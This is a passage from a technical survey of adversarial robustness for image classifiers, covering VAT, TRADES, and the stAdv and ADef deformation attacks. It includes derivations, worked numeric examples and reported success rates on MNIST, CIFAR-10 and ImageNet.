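
The tiny offset can also be lost to rounding. CleverHans computes in 32-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. An offset of length one millionth, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by about 0.00000002. Most of the brighter pixel values therefore round back to their original values, and the network receives a different direction from the one the algorithm drew. A larger offset avoids this but makes the quadratic approximation less accurate.

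The sign ambiguity matters more for an attack than for training. The two-pixel image lies 0.277 from the decision boundary, so no perturbation of length 0.1 can change its label. A perturbation of length 2.0 is long enough, but the random start determines its sign in the basic algorithm. In half of all runs the logit falls to −8.6 and the label flips, while in the other half it rises to 11.4 and the classifier assigns the correct label a probability near 1. On a test set of such images, adversarial accuracy under this attack would be about 50%, although a single step along the loss gradient would reduce it to zero.

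### How robust VAT makes a network

A small KL penalty should make a network more robust, and Pinsker's inequality helps quantify this. Let $g$ be the gap between the two largest output probabilities. For another class to become as likely as the predicted one, the KL divergence must reach at least $g^2/2$. If the output is 0.8 and 0.2, the gap is 0.6 and the bound is 0.18, close to the exact value of 0.193. If the largest KL divergence within an L2 ball is below the bound, no perturbation in that ball can change the predicted label.

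For the two-pixel classifier, the largest KL divergence at length 0.1 is 0.022, so its prediction is safe at that length. This result is reliable because the model is small enough that the true maximum can be found. For a deep network, power iteration finds one perturbation, whose KL divergence may be well below the maximum. The penalty measured during training can therefore be small even if a perturbation in another direction flips the label.

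Miyato and colleagues tested robustness on CIFAR-10 in 2017 with two convolutional networks, one trained with VAT and one without. They made two altered versions of each picture, one using the virtual adversarial perturbation computed for each network. Both networks then classified both versions at a range of perturbation lengths.

Both networks made more errors as the length of the perturbation increased. At lengths around 0.1, people could hardly tell the altered images from the originals. At lengths around 1, the images were badly corrupted but still just recognisable. The VAT-trained network made far fewer errors than the other at this length, whichever network was used to generate the perturbation. Miyato and colleagues plot the error rates as curves but give no percentages.

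At still greater perturbation lengths the order reversed, and the VAT-trained network's predictions changed from the original label more often than those of the network trained without VAT. Miyato and colleagues consider this the more natural behaviour, because the images were by then too corrupted for the original label to be worth preserving. Testing only at one very large length would still have made the VAT-trained network appear less robust.

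The experiment shows that VAT protects a network against the kind of perturbation used to train it. It is weak evidence of robustness to other perturbations of the same length, because the attack did not search for the one most likely to cause an error. Training on large gradient-sign steps gave no robustness against PGD, and VAT may have a similar weakness because it also usually trains on perturbations from a single gradient, although its random start makes them more varied. Measuring the VAT-trained network's adversarial accuracy would require attacking it with many-step PGD or AutoAttack within a stated L2 limit.

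The perturbations that work best in training can be too large for an attacker to use unnoticed. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation length with the best validation results produced images that Miyato and colleagues describe as "on the verge of total corruption". A good length for regularisation is therefore not necessarily a sensible limit for a robustness test.

### TRADES and multi-step KL training

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a similar loss with robustness as its aim. It adds to the cross-entropy loss on the clean image the largest KL divergence that a permitted change can cause:

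$$-\log p_y \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|x+\delta)\,\big]$$

Zhang and colleagues derived this loss by splitting a network's errors under attack into two groups. The first contains images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. The second contains images that it classifies correctly but that lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. If a network misclassifies 10% of clean images and an attacker can flip another 30%, its total error under attack is 40%. The cross-entropy term reduces the first group and the KL term the second, while $\beta$ sets how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

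TRADES replaces VAT's L2 ball with an L-infinity ball, and its power iteration with a version of PGD that increases the KL divergence. PGD takes many small steps, so it can follow the curvature of the KL divergence, while VAT relies on one quadratic approximation around the image. The gradient is zero at the clean image, so TRADES, like VAT, starts its search from a random nearby point.

The random start matters less in TRADES. The first step may still move away from the boundary, but each later step uses a new gradient, and each training pass starts from a different point. The search can still stop at a local maximum, so a low KL penalty is only an estimate and does not prove that the worst permitted change has a small effect.

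Robust training still widely uses losses of this type, together with larger networks and more training images. These losses still use a network's output on a clean image as the reference for its output on the altered one. The KL term needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled images, as VAT does. A longer search has replaced the single power iteration, because training now aims to withstand a determined attacker.

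### Whether the objective makes a separate threat model

The virtual adversarial method, which attack libraries list beside PGD, lets the attacker make any change up to length $\epsilon$ in the L2 norm, as in an L2 version of PGD. A network that keeps the correct label under every such change also keeps it under the virtual adversarial perturbation, so in terms of the permitted set, robustness to this method is not a separate property.

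The change with the largest KL divergence does not always flip the label. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and only two changes to the input are possible. The first turns the probabilities into 0.49 and 0.51, which flips the label with a KL divergence of only 0.0008. The second turns them into 0.90 and 0.10, which has a KL divergence of 0.49 but does not flip the label. An attacker maximising the KL divergence would choose the second, even though the first would have flipped the label.

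Working without labels is an advantage in training, where unlabelled images are plentiful, but it makes little difference to an attack. An attack only needs to target images the model classifies correctly, because adversarial accuracy already counts the others as errors. For these images, the model's prediction is the same as the true label, so an attacker can use the prediction instead. The PGD attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox does this unless the user supplies true labels.

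A different attacker goal could still justify a separate threat model. Some systems use the probabilities as well as the label, for instance to send uncertain images to a person for review. An attacker might then gain by making a correct classification look uncertain or an incorrect one look certain. But KL divergence can grow whether the classifier becomes more or less certain, so even this attacker would do better with an objective that specifies the desired direction. For the usual goal of causing a wrong answer, the virtual adversarial method is another way to search an L2 ball, and its results belong with those of other L2 attacks.

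### The same objective with image transformations

The KL objective can also be combined with a different permitted set. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* replaces the added perturbation with a transformation $f_\phi$, whose parameters $\phi$ might describe a rotation, a bend or a change of colour. The search is then for

$$\phi^* = \underset{\|\phi\| \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|f_\phi(x))\,\big]$$

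If $f_\phi(x) = x + \phi$ and the norm is L2, this is the ordinary virtual adversarial perturbation. For other transformations, the transformed image must change smoothly with the parameters, and some setting of the parameters must leave the image unchanged. At that setting the KL divergence and its gradient are zero, so the same quadratic approximation and power iteration apply. The matrix $H$ has one row for each transformation parameter instead of one for each pixel value.

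Three of the transformations move pixels. An affine transformation shifts, rotates, stretches or shears the whole image. A thin-plate spline bends the image smoothly by moving a four-by-four grid of control points. A flow field gives every pixel its own horizontal and vertical offset. All three compute the new image's colours by interpolating between neighbouring pixels. The search size and limits for CIFAR-10 are as follows.

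| Change to the image | Parameters to choose | Limit $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Added perturbation, as in VAT | 3,072 | 6.0 |
| Affine transformation | 6 | 0.6 |
| Thin-plate spline | 32 | 1 |
| Flow field | 2,048 | 0.01 |

The limits on added perturbations and flow fields apply to different quantities, so a larger number does not mean a more visible change. The limit on added perturbations applies to rescaled images, not to pixel values between 0 and 1. The flow-field limit covers the offsets of all 1,024 pixels together. If every pixel moves by the same distance, that distance is at most about a hundredth of a pixel width, so this setting regularises the network without testing it against visible deformations.

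The argument for transformations is that an L2 ball has the same radius in every direction, whatever the picture shows. If the ball is small, two images of the same class may lie too far apart for the penalty to connect them. If it is large, it may include images of another class, and the penalty then trains the network to give both classes the same output. A slight rotation can change many pixel values by a large amount, but a picture of a cat still shows a cat. The method relies on the chosen transformations preserving the class, which has to be judged for each dataset because, for example, rotating a handwritten 6 far enough makes it a 9.

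*Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* reports lower test errors than VAT and three other methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with few labels. These are again errors on clean images, so they do not measure resistance to an attacker who deforms the image. Attacks that use a label to search for a harmful deformation already existed. The paper compares its transformations with these attacks and finds the same relationship as between virtual and ordinary adversarial perturbations. The attacks search for a transformation that causes a wrong answer, while the training method searches for the one that changes the output most.

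## Spatially transformed adversarial examples

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced stAdv, an attack that uses a label to search for a harmful deformation. The paper starts from a distinction in computer graphics between an object's lighting and material, which determine how bright each point is, and its geometry, which determines where each point appears in the image. Earlier attacks mostly changed the brightness, whereas stAdv changes only the geometry. The attacker has white-box access to the classifier and tries to make it predict a chosen wrong class.

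### The displacement field and bilinear sampling

In stAdv, the displacement field gives each pixel $i$ of the altered image a horizontal and a vertical offset, $(\Delta u_i, \Delta v_i)$, to the location in the original image from which it takes its value. For example, if the image shifts one pixel to the right, each pixel takes its value from one pixel to its left. Working backwards from the altered image gives every pixel exactly one value, whereas pushing the original pixels forwards could leave holes.

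The position $(u_i, v_i)$ from which a pixel reads usually falls between pixel centres. Bilinear sampling then takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, $N(u_i, v_i)$:

$$x'_i = \sum_{q \in N(u_i, v_i)} x_q\,(1-|u_i-u_q|)\,(1-|v_i-v_q|)$$

The weights add up to one, and closer pixels get more weight. A position a quarter of the way from one pixel to its right-hand neighbour gets 75% of its value from the first and 25% from the second. An average of values between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1, so the result needs no clipping. But averaging can produce a grey that was not in the original, so a deformation preserves colours only approximately.

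The attacker needs to know how the loss changes as the offsets change, and bilinear sampling lets them compute this. A small shift in the reading position changes the weights slightly, so the new pixel value changes continuously. If each pixel instead copied the nearest original pixel, its value would stay constant until the reading position passed the midpoint between two pixels, and would then jump. The gradient would be zero almost everywhere, so the attacker could not use it to adjust the offsets.

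In *Spatial Transformer Networks*, Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) had already derived the gradients of bilinear sampling for networks that learn to crop or straighten their own inputs. Between two pixels in the same row, the derivative with respect to horizontal position is the right pixel's value minus the left one's. At a pixel centre, the slopes on the two sides can differ, so the derivative may not exist there. They use sub-gradients, which generalise the derivative to functions with such kinks. An attack that starts from the undeformed image begins with every sampling position at a pixel centre.

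The derivative also depends only on the nearest pixels. A pixel in a flat region two pixels from an edge has zero gradient, even though a large enough displacement would reach the edge. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) calls the gradients of bilinear sampling "poor" and proposes estimating them from several sample points.

### A half-pixel shift in one row

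Suppose a row of six pixels has three black pixels followed by three white ones. Each pixel takes its new value from the point half a pixel to its left, and the image is also black beyond the left end of the row.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Change | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

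The fourth pixel now takes its value from midway between a black and a white pixel, so its value falls by 0.5. The other five pixels have the same displacement, but each takes its value from between two equal pixels and does not change.

A half-pixel shift moves and softens this edge only slightly, but it changes pixel values by 0.5, about 16 times the customary L-infinity limit of 8/255. To stay within that limit here, the shift could be at most about a thirty-second of a pixel. A half-pixel shift stays within the limit only where neighbouring pixels differ by no more than 16 brightness levels. If the same edge runs from top to bottom of a CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels change by 0.5 in each of three colours. The L2 norm of that change is 4.9, nearly ten times the common limit of 0.5.

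Small deformations can therefore lie far outside the small balls that norm limits define. Conversely, an attacker limited to 8/255 can add a faint pattern to a uniformly white background, but no small displacement can produce it, because all nearby pixels have the same value.

### Why the attack acts at edges

The chain rule connects the gradient for a displacement with the input gradient used in the gradient-sign attack. For a horizontal offset,

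$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta u_i} = \sum_c \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{i,c}} \cdot \frac{\partial x'_{i,c}}{\partial u_i}$$

where $c$ runs over the colours. The first factor is the loss gradient for that pixel value, computed at the current deformed image. The second is the horizontal slope of the original image at the position from which the pixel reads. Vertical offsets use the vertical slope in the same way.

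Suppose the loss gradient in the row above is −0.6 at the fourth pixel and −6 at the fifth. The gradient-sign attack darkens both by the same amount. The slope to the left of the fourth pixel is 1, so a deformation that reads its value from half a pixel to the left darkens it by 0.5 and raises the loss by about 0.3. The slope at the fifth pixel is zero, so the same displacement has no effect there, even though the loss gradient is ten times as large.

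Under the linear approximation, horizontal offsets of up to $\rho$ pixels can raise the loss on a greyscale image by $\rho \sum_i |g_i s_i|$, where $g_i$ are the loss gradients and $s_i$ the horizontal slopes, compared with $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$ for the gradient-sign attack. To first order, a deformation works like a pixel attack whose limit at each pixel is proportional to the local slope. The attacker has less freedom in a colour image, because one offset moves all three colour values together. If a shift raises the loss through the red value and lowers it through the blue value, the two effects partly cancel.

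Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) derive the same product of gradients for ADef, an attack that builds the deformation step by step, and also conclude that the displacements concentrate at edges. The fields that Xiao and colleagues plotted fit this pattern, with displacements gathered along the outline of the digit on MNIST and usually larger near edges on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues took this as a sign that edges are important for misleading classifiers. But a small displacement can change pixel values only where neighbouring pixels differ, so an attack of this kind would concentrate displacements at edges whichever features the classifier relied on.

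Which edges the attack displaces is more informative because it depends on the loss gradient. In a photograph of a mountain bike and other objects, nearly 90% of the displacement fell on the bike, whether the target class was goldfish, Maltese dog or tabby cat.

### The objective and the smoothness penalty

To find the displacement field $f$, Xiao and colleagues minimise the sum of a misclassification loss and a smoothness penalty:

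$$f^* = \underset{f}{\arg\min}\ L_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau\, L_{\text{flow}}(f)$$

The misclassification loss compares the logit of the target class $t$ with the largest of the other logits, both computed on the deformed image:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\Big(\max_{k \neq t} z_k - z_t,\ \kappa\Big)$$

Xiao and colleagues used $\kappa = 0$, so the loss falls as the target class's score approaches the highest score among the other classes, and stays at zero once the target leads. The constant $\kappa$ is meant to control how confident the wrong answer must be. To require a positive margin, the formula would need $-\kappa$ where it has $\kappa$. As printed, a positive $\kappa$ would make the loss stop falling while another class was still ahead.

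The smoothness penalty adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

Here $N(p)$ contains the pixels next to $p$, and the weight $\tau$ converts these differences into logits. Suppose each pixel has four neighbours and one pixel moves by half a pixel while its neighbours stay still. Each of the four differences is 0.5 and appears twice in the sum, once from either side, so the penalty is 4. At $\tau = 0.05$, the value in the main experiments, this adds 0.2 to the objective. If a block of 10 by 10 pixels moves together by the same distance, only the 40 pairs along its border have differences. The penalty is then 40, which adds 2.0 to the objective, so moving a hundred pixels together adds only ten times as much as moving one alone.

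The penalty measures only how pixels move relative to their neighbours, so shifting the whole image by five pixels adds nothing to it. The penalty is also the same for gradual and abrupt changes of equal size. If the displacement along a row rises from zero to one pixel, the differences add up to one whether the rise happens in a single jump or in ten equal steps, so an image with a low penalty can still have a visible tear.

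In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) found that the attack tends to rearrange pixels within small regions, whatever the value of $\tau$, and rarely deforms a whole shape. They say this happens because small rearrangements where colours change sharply are enough to mislead the classifier, and because nothing in the objective describes a coordinated movement such as a rotation.

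Xiao and colleagues minimise the objective with L-BFGS, an optimiser that chooses its steps by using recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. A line search shortens any step that does not lower the objective enough. *stadv*, a public implementation in TensorFlow, applies the deformation in a layer directly after the network's input, so backpropagation computes the gradient for every offset. L-BFGS is meant for smooth functions, but bilinear sampling and the penalty both have kinks, so the search can fail even when a harmful deformation exists.

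A larger $\tau$ makes the field smoother and reduces distortion, but the attack fails more often. For the additional images in their appendix, Xiao and colleagues searched values of $\tau$ from 0.0005 to 0.05 for the one that achieved the target class with the least deformation.

### Success rates in 2018

The attack almost always succeeded against networks without a defence. Xiao and colleagues tested three MNIST networks, which classified between 98.58% and 99.11% of the unaltered digits correctly, and two CIFAR-10 networks, with accuracies of 93.16% and 95.82%. They then tested networks with the same architectures after adversarial training, and compared the attack with two pixel attacks, the gradient-sign attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The latter uses an optimiser to find a small pixel change that produces the target class. The pixel attacks had an L-infinity limit of 0.3 on MNIST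 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Network | No defence, stAdv | PGD-trained, gradient-sign | PGD-trained, Carlini–Wagner | PGD-trained, stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.95% | 4.4% | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| MNIST, model B | 99.98% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.82% |
| MNIST, model C | 100.00% | 2.1% | 0.98% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 99.56% | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
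| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet34 | 98.84% | 14.9% | 13.90% | 31.6% |

Two other defences gave similar results. One was training on gradient-sign examples, and the other, ensemble adversarial training, also used examples computed on other networks. Across all three defences and five architectures, stAdv succeeded in 28% to 50% of cases and the pixel attacks in 1% to 23%. The paper's text overstates the gap in its own results, giving less than 10% for the pixel attacks and more than 30% for stAdv.

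For ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues show successful examples but give no success rate. In one, an adversarially trained network recognised a cinema after both pixel attacks but classified the deformed version as a missile. Aydin, Sen and colleagues later reimplemented stAdv for *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021). Against an undefended network, their version had a success rate of 98.8% on 903 ImageNet-type photographs from a 2017 attack competition. On CIFAR-10 it reached 97.3%, close to the original result.

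### What the comparison with pixel attacks measures

The higher success rates of stAdv against PGD-trained networks are good evidence that robustness to small pixel changes need not extend to deformations. They do not make stAdv a stronger attack in general, because the pixel attacks were limited to the set of changes the networks had been trained against and stAdv was not. The row example shows how easily a deformation leaves that set.

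The pixel attacks in this comparison may also have been weak. Against the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the gradient-sign attack at the same limit succeeded on about 36% of the images the network had classified correctly. Xiao and colleagues report 14.9% and 22.8%. The gap may exist partly because a targeted attack has to produce one particular class. It is also unclear whether Xiao and colleagues computed the examples on the defended networks or computed them on undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones. If they used undefended networks, a full white-box attack would probably succeed more often, both with deformations and with pixel changes.

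Aydin and colleagues found the opposite order in 2021. Against a PGD-trained ResNet50, a larger network of the same family, stAdv succeeded in 27% of cases, the gradient-sign attack in 32% and the Carlini–Wagner attack in 68%. They state an L-infinity limit of 8/255 for the whole comparison. If this limit also applied to the deformed images, it would have ruled out most displacements at strong edges and could explain the reversal.

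Sun and colleagues replaced the smoothness penalty with a fixed limit on the offsets and attacked networks trained against PGD with different numbers of steps. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, networks trained with more PGD steps were more robust to the limited deformations. This fits the chain rule, because a network with smaller loss gradients also has smaller gradients for displacements. However, networks trained with more steps tended to be less robust to rotations and shifts of the whole image. Training against pixel changes can thus give some protection against small local deformations, but the 2018 success rates show that it is far from complete.

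Xiao and colleagues also tried to undo the attack by blurring each image with a 3 by 3 average. This restored the correct class for 59% to 80% of the deformed digits and for 45% and 50% of the deformed CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network. They cite recovery rates of around 70% for gradient-sign examples and 80% for Carlini–Wagner examples. When they included the blur in the network under attack, stAdv again succeeded nearly every time.

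### The human study

To test whether deformed images look natural, Xiao and colleagues generated 600 images from an ImageNet-like collection and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each trial, participants saw an original and its deformed version side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Each person could complete at most 50 trials, and 93 people gave 2,740 answers in total.

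Participants chose the deformed image in 47.01% of trials, with a reported uncertainty of 1.96 percentage points. If nobody could see a difference, the expected share would be 50%. If the 2,740 answers were independent, the standard error would be just under one percentage point, putting the result about three standard errors below 50%. People apparently had a slight preference for the originals, although answers from the same person are not fully independent.

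The study compared deformed images only with their originals. It included no images from the gradient-sign or Carlini–Wagner attacks, so it cannot show that deformations are less noticeable than pixel changes. Xiao and colleagues base that claim on example pictures. Participants also did not have to name the object, so the study did not directly test whether people would still give the altered image its original label.

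Longer viewing makes the deformations easier to spot. Aydin and colleagues showed 77 participants pairs of images made from ten photographs, with no time limit, and asked whether the second image was the same as the first or slightly distorted. Participants answered "the same" for 87.01% of identical pairs but 50.51% of pairs with an stAdv image. An attacker's task is much easier when the image only has to pass at a glance than when a person will compare it with the original.

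### A soft penalty sets no fixed budget

The smoothness penalty in stAdv discourages large distortions but sets no limit on them, so there is no fixed set of allowed perturbations. Because the amount of deformation can vary between images, an stAdv success rate does not correspond to one limit for all images, as an adversarial accuracy at 8/255 does.

If two networks each score an image's true class 4 logits above the target class, and this lead shrinks in proportion to the smoothness penalty, then a network that switches to the target class at a penalty of 100 withstands five times as much deformation as one that switches at 20.

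| | Cost of success on A, in logits | Cost of success on B, in logits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 0.05$ | 1.0 | 5.0 | Succeeds only on A |
| $\tau = 0.005$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | Succeeds on both |

At the larger weight, the penalty for deforming B's image exceeds the 4 logits the attack would gain, so the optimiser leaves the image unchanged. At the smaller weight, both success rates are 100% and the difference in robustness disappears. Multiplying B's logits by ten would raise its lead to 40 and make the attack succeed at $\tau = 0.05$ as well, without changing B's predictions.

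Reporting the size of the deformations helps only partly. In their appendix, Xiao and colleagues give an average root-mean-square displacement of 0.0518 for MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.0566 between images. Because the standard deviation is larger than the average, the average is a poor description of individual attacks. They also do not state whether the unit is a pixel or a fraction of the image's width.

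Later attacks, several of which *STBA* (2024) reviews, keep the displacement field but apply it to something other than the full-colour image. Aydin and colleagues deform only the colour information, not the brightness. Their attack succeeded on 98.1% of the CIFAR-10 images they tested when offsets were unlimited, and on 88.8% when each offset was restricted to less than one pixel in either direction. The Elastic attack in the ImageNet-UA benchmark, which *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) describes as a modification of stAdv, also limits the displacement field, using a fixed budget so that different networks are tested under the same limit.

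## ADef, which builds the deformation step by step

The results of stAdv depend on how heavily the attacker weights smoothness. ADef has the simpler aim of finding the smallest displacement field that carries an image across the decision boundary between its current class and another. Alaifari and colleagues came across stAdv while writing up ADef in 2018. Their method first appeared in a master's thesis by Gauksson (2017), *Adversarial perturbations and deformations for convolutional neural networks*. Gauksson treated the classifier as a black box and estimated its derivatives numerically, which takes many queries. The 2018 version uses the network's own gradients.

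### From DeepFool to displacement fields

ADef builds on DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard proposed in 2015 for pixel changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, the decision boundary is flat and the shortest path to it follows from a formula. The two-pixel classifier has a logit of 1.386 and weights of (3, 4), so the shortest change that brings the logit to zero is

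$$-\frac{1.386}{3^2+4^2}\,(3, 4) = (-0.166, -0.222)$$

which has a length of 0.277. A deep network is not linear, so DeepFool takes this step for a linear approximation of the network, computes a new approximation at the point it reaches, and repeats until the label changes.

ADef takes the same kind of step, but with offsets as the unknowns. Suppose the network correctly assigns the image $x$ to class $y$, and the attacker is aiming for class $t$. Write $x_f$ for the image deformed by the field $f$, and define the score difference

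$$m(f) = z_t(x_f) - z_y(x_f)$$

With no deformation, $m(0)$ is negative because class $y$ is ahead. The attacker wants the smallest field that raises $m$ to zero. Near the zero field,

$$m(f) \approx m(0) + \sum_i a_i \cdot f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the offset of pixel $i$, and $a_i$ gives the rate at which the score difference changes as that pixel's reading position moves horizontally or vertically. By the chain rule, $a_i$ is the input gradient of the score difference at the pixel multiplied by the local slope of the image.

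Setting the right-hand side to zero gives one equation with two unknowns per pixel, so it has infinitely many solutions. ADef takes the one with the smallest sum of squared offsets. Any part of the field at right angles to $a$ would add to this sum without changing the score difference, so the solution is a multiple of $a$:

$$f_i = \frac{-m(0)}{\sum_j |a_j|^2}\, a_i$$

Suppose class $y$ leads by 1 logit and only two pixels lie on edges. Moving the first pixel's reading position one pixel to the right would raise the score difference by 3, and moving the second's would raise it by 4. ADef then moves the two positions to the right by $3/25 = 0.12$ and $4/25 = 0.16$ pixels. The predicted gain is $3 \times 0.12 + 4 \times 0.16 = 1$, exactly enough for a tie.

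Multiplying the network's logits by ten multiplies $m(0)$ and every $a_i$ by ten, and these factors cancel in the formula. The sizes of ADef's fields therefore do not depend on the scale of the logits, but stAdv's success rate at a fixed smoothness weight does.

### Field size, smoothing and the choice of target

Alaifari and colleagues measure a field by its largest offset:

$$\|f\|_T = \max_i |f_i|$$

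With a field of size 3, each pixel's value comes from at most three pixels away. Size measures the field rather than the difference between two images, so two fields of different sizes can produce the same image, for instance if they differ only inside a uniformly white area.

The formula for the step minimises the sum of squared offsets, not the largest offset. In the example with two edge pixels, moving both by $1/7$, or 0.143 pixels, would also close the gap, and would reduce the largest offset from 0.16 pixels. The gradient-sign attack changes every pixel equally because this keeps the largest change as small as possible. ADef measures a deformation by its largest offset, so its step is slightly larger than necessary, even where the linear approximation is exact.

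Solving for each pixel separately can give a jagged field. ADef therefore applies a Gaussian filter, which replaces each offset with a weighted average of the offsets around it, giving nearby pixels more weight. Filtering the finished field would usually weaken it and leave the image short of the boundary. Instead, ADef searches only among fields $f = Su$, where $S$ is the filter and $u$ is any field. The filter gives pixel $i$ the same weight in the average for pixel $j$ as $j$ has in the average for $i$, so it can move from one factor of the product to the other: $a \cdot Su = Sa \cdot u$. The smallest suitable $u$ is then a multiple of $Sa$, and filtering it once more gives the field:

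$$f = \frac{-m(0)}{\sum_j |(Sa)_j|^2}\, S(Sa)$$

The filter's standard deviation sets how far the averaging reaches. The filter is not a term in an objective, unlike the smoothness penalty in stAdv, which is weighed against the misclassification loss.

The attacker can fix the target class or let ADef choose it. To choose, ADef computes a field for each of several candidate classes and keeps the smallest field. The best target depends strongly on the image. For one handwritten 9, Alaifari and colleagues needed a field of 0.57 pixels to reach the class "4" and 2.53 pixels to reach "1".

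The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. A class that trails by 2 logits has a nearer boundary than one that trails by 1 if its score difference is more than twice as sensitive to the offsets.

### The algorithm

1. Classify the image and note its class $y$.
2. For each candidate class $t$, compute the score difference and its input gradient at the current image, then multiply the gradient by the image slopes to get $a$.
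3. Filter $a$ and use the formula above to compute a smooth field for each candidate.
4. Keep the field with the smallest largest offset.
5. Deform the current image with this field, and add the field to a running total.
6. Classify the result. If the class is still $y$, return to step 2 with the deformed image.
7. If the image comes to rest on the boundary without crossing it, multiply the total field by $1+\eta$ and apply it to the original image.

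The linear equation solves for a tie between the two classes, so step 7 multiplies the total field by an overshoot factor $1+\eta$ to push the image a little further. Alaifari and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.2 on MNIST and 0.1 on ImageNet, which increases a total field of 0.5 pixels to 0.6 or 0.55. For DeepFool, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives a factor of 1.02 as an example.

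The running total of the offsets only approximates the combined deformation. After two iterations, the correct reading position for a pixel is the pixel's position plus the second offset, plus the first field's offset at that new position. The total instead uses the first field's offset at the original pixel. These two offsets are identical for a uniform shift and nearly identical for a smooth field with small offsets.

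### Results on MNIST and ImageNet

Alaifari and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks for MNIST and two published networks for ImageNet, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. They counted an attack as successful if the network misclassified the deformed image and the total deformation field was no larger than 3 pixels. The success rates below cover only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, and the averages cover only successful attacks.

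| Network | Accuracy without attack | ADef success | Average field size, pixels | Average L-infinity change | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 98.99% | 99.85% | 1.20 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| MNIST-B | 98.91% | 99.51% | 1.08 | 0.77 | 4.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 77.56% | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.97% | 99.78% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 4.2 |

In his lecture slides *Adversarial deformations for DNNs*, Alberti (2019) reports a similar success rate of 99.90% for another MNIST network, after an average of 9.8 iterations. He is one of ADef's inventors, so this is not an independent replication.

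The ImageNet fields are far smaller relative to the image. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide, so the average field is about 4% of the width. The ImageNet images were 299 pixels wide for Inception-v3 and 224 for ResNet-101, so the average field is about 0.2% of the width. Alaifari and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet networks are much more vulnerable to deformations.

Part of this gap may arise because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some very similar, and ADef aimed only for the class with the second-highest probability there. One of Alberti's examples turns a ptarmigan into a partridge, a much smaller mistake than reading a 9 as a 1. Reaching an unrelated class takes more deformation. In another example, a field of 0.90 pixels changes the label of a picture of figs to "grocery store", while changing it to "gazelle" takes 2.60 pixels.

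The 3-pixel limit is also generous for MNIST, where it is more than a tenth of the image's width. Alaifari and colleagues observe that some deformed digits had begun to look like the target class. In one case, the top of a 4 had curved towards the shape of a 9. A person might also read such a digit as a 9, in which case it is not an adversarial example. The researchers did not test how people read the deformed digits, so the MNIST success rates may include images whose correct label had changed.

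Smoother fields make the attack harder. On Inception-v3, Alaifari and colleagues repeated the experiment with filters of different widths.

| Standard deviation of the filter, pixels | ADef success | Average field size, pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 |

The averages understate how much larger the fields become because they exclude every field above 3 pixels, and with the widest filter nearly a third of the attacks failed. Some of the images from those failed attacks may still look harmless to a person. Alaifari and colleagues call the limit "rather conservative" for smooth fields on large images, where a broad, gentle bend can shift parts of the image by more than 3 pixels without being obvious.

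A deformation can also be visible when its largest offset is small. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, use the same kind of measure but point out that moving each pixel independently by up to one pixel can make an image look pixelated. They therefore also limit how much the offsets of neighbouring pixels may differ. The size of a deformation field in pixels is informative only alongside some measure of its smoothness, which for ADef is the width of the filter.

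### Training against PGD and against ADef

Alaifari and colleagues also trained new copies of the two MNIST networks, some on PGD examples and some on ADef examples, and attacked each copy with both methods. Their PGD attack took 40 steps with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, and ADef kept its limit of 3 pixels.

| Network | Trained on | Accuracy without attack | PGD success | ADef success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
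| MNIST-A | PGD examples | 98.36% | 5.81% | 6.67% |
| MNIST-A | ADef examples | 98.95% | 100.00% | 54.16% |
| MNIST-B | PGD examples | 98.74% | 5.84% | 20.35% |
| MNIST-B | ADef examples | 98.79% | 100.00% | 45.07% |

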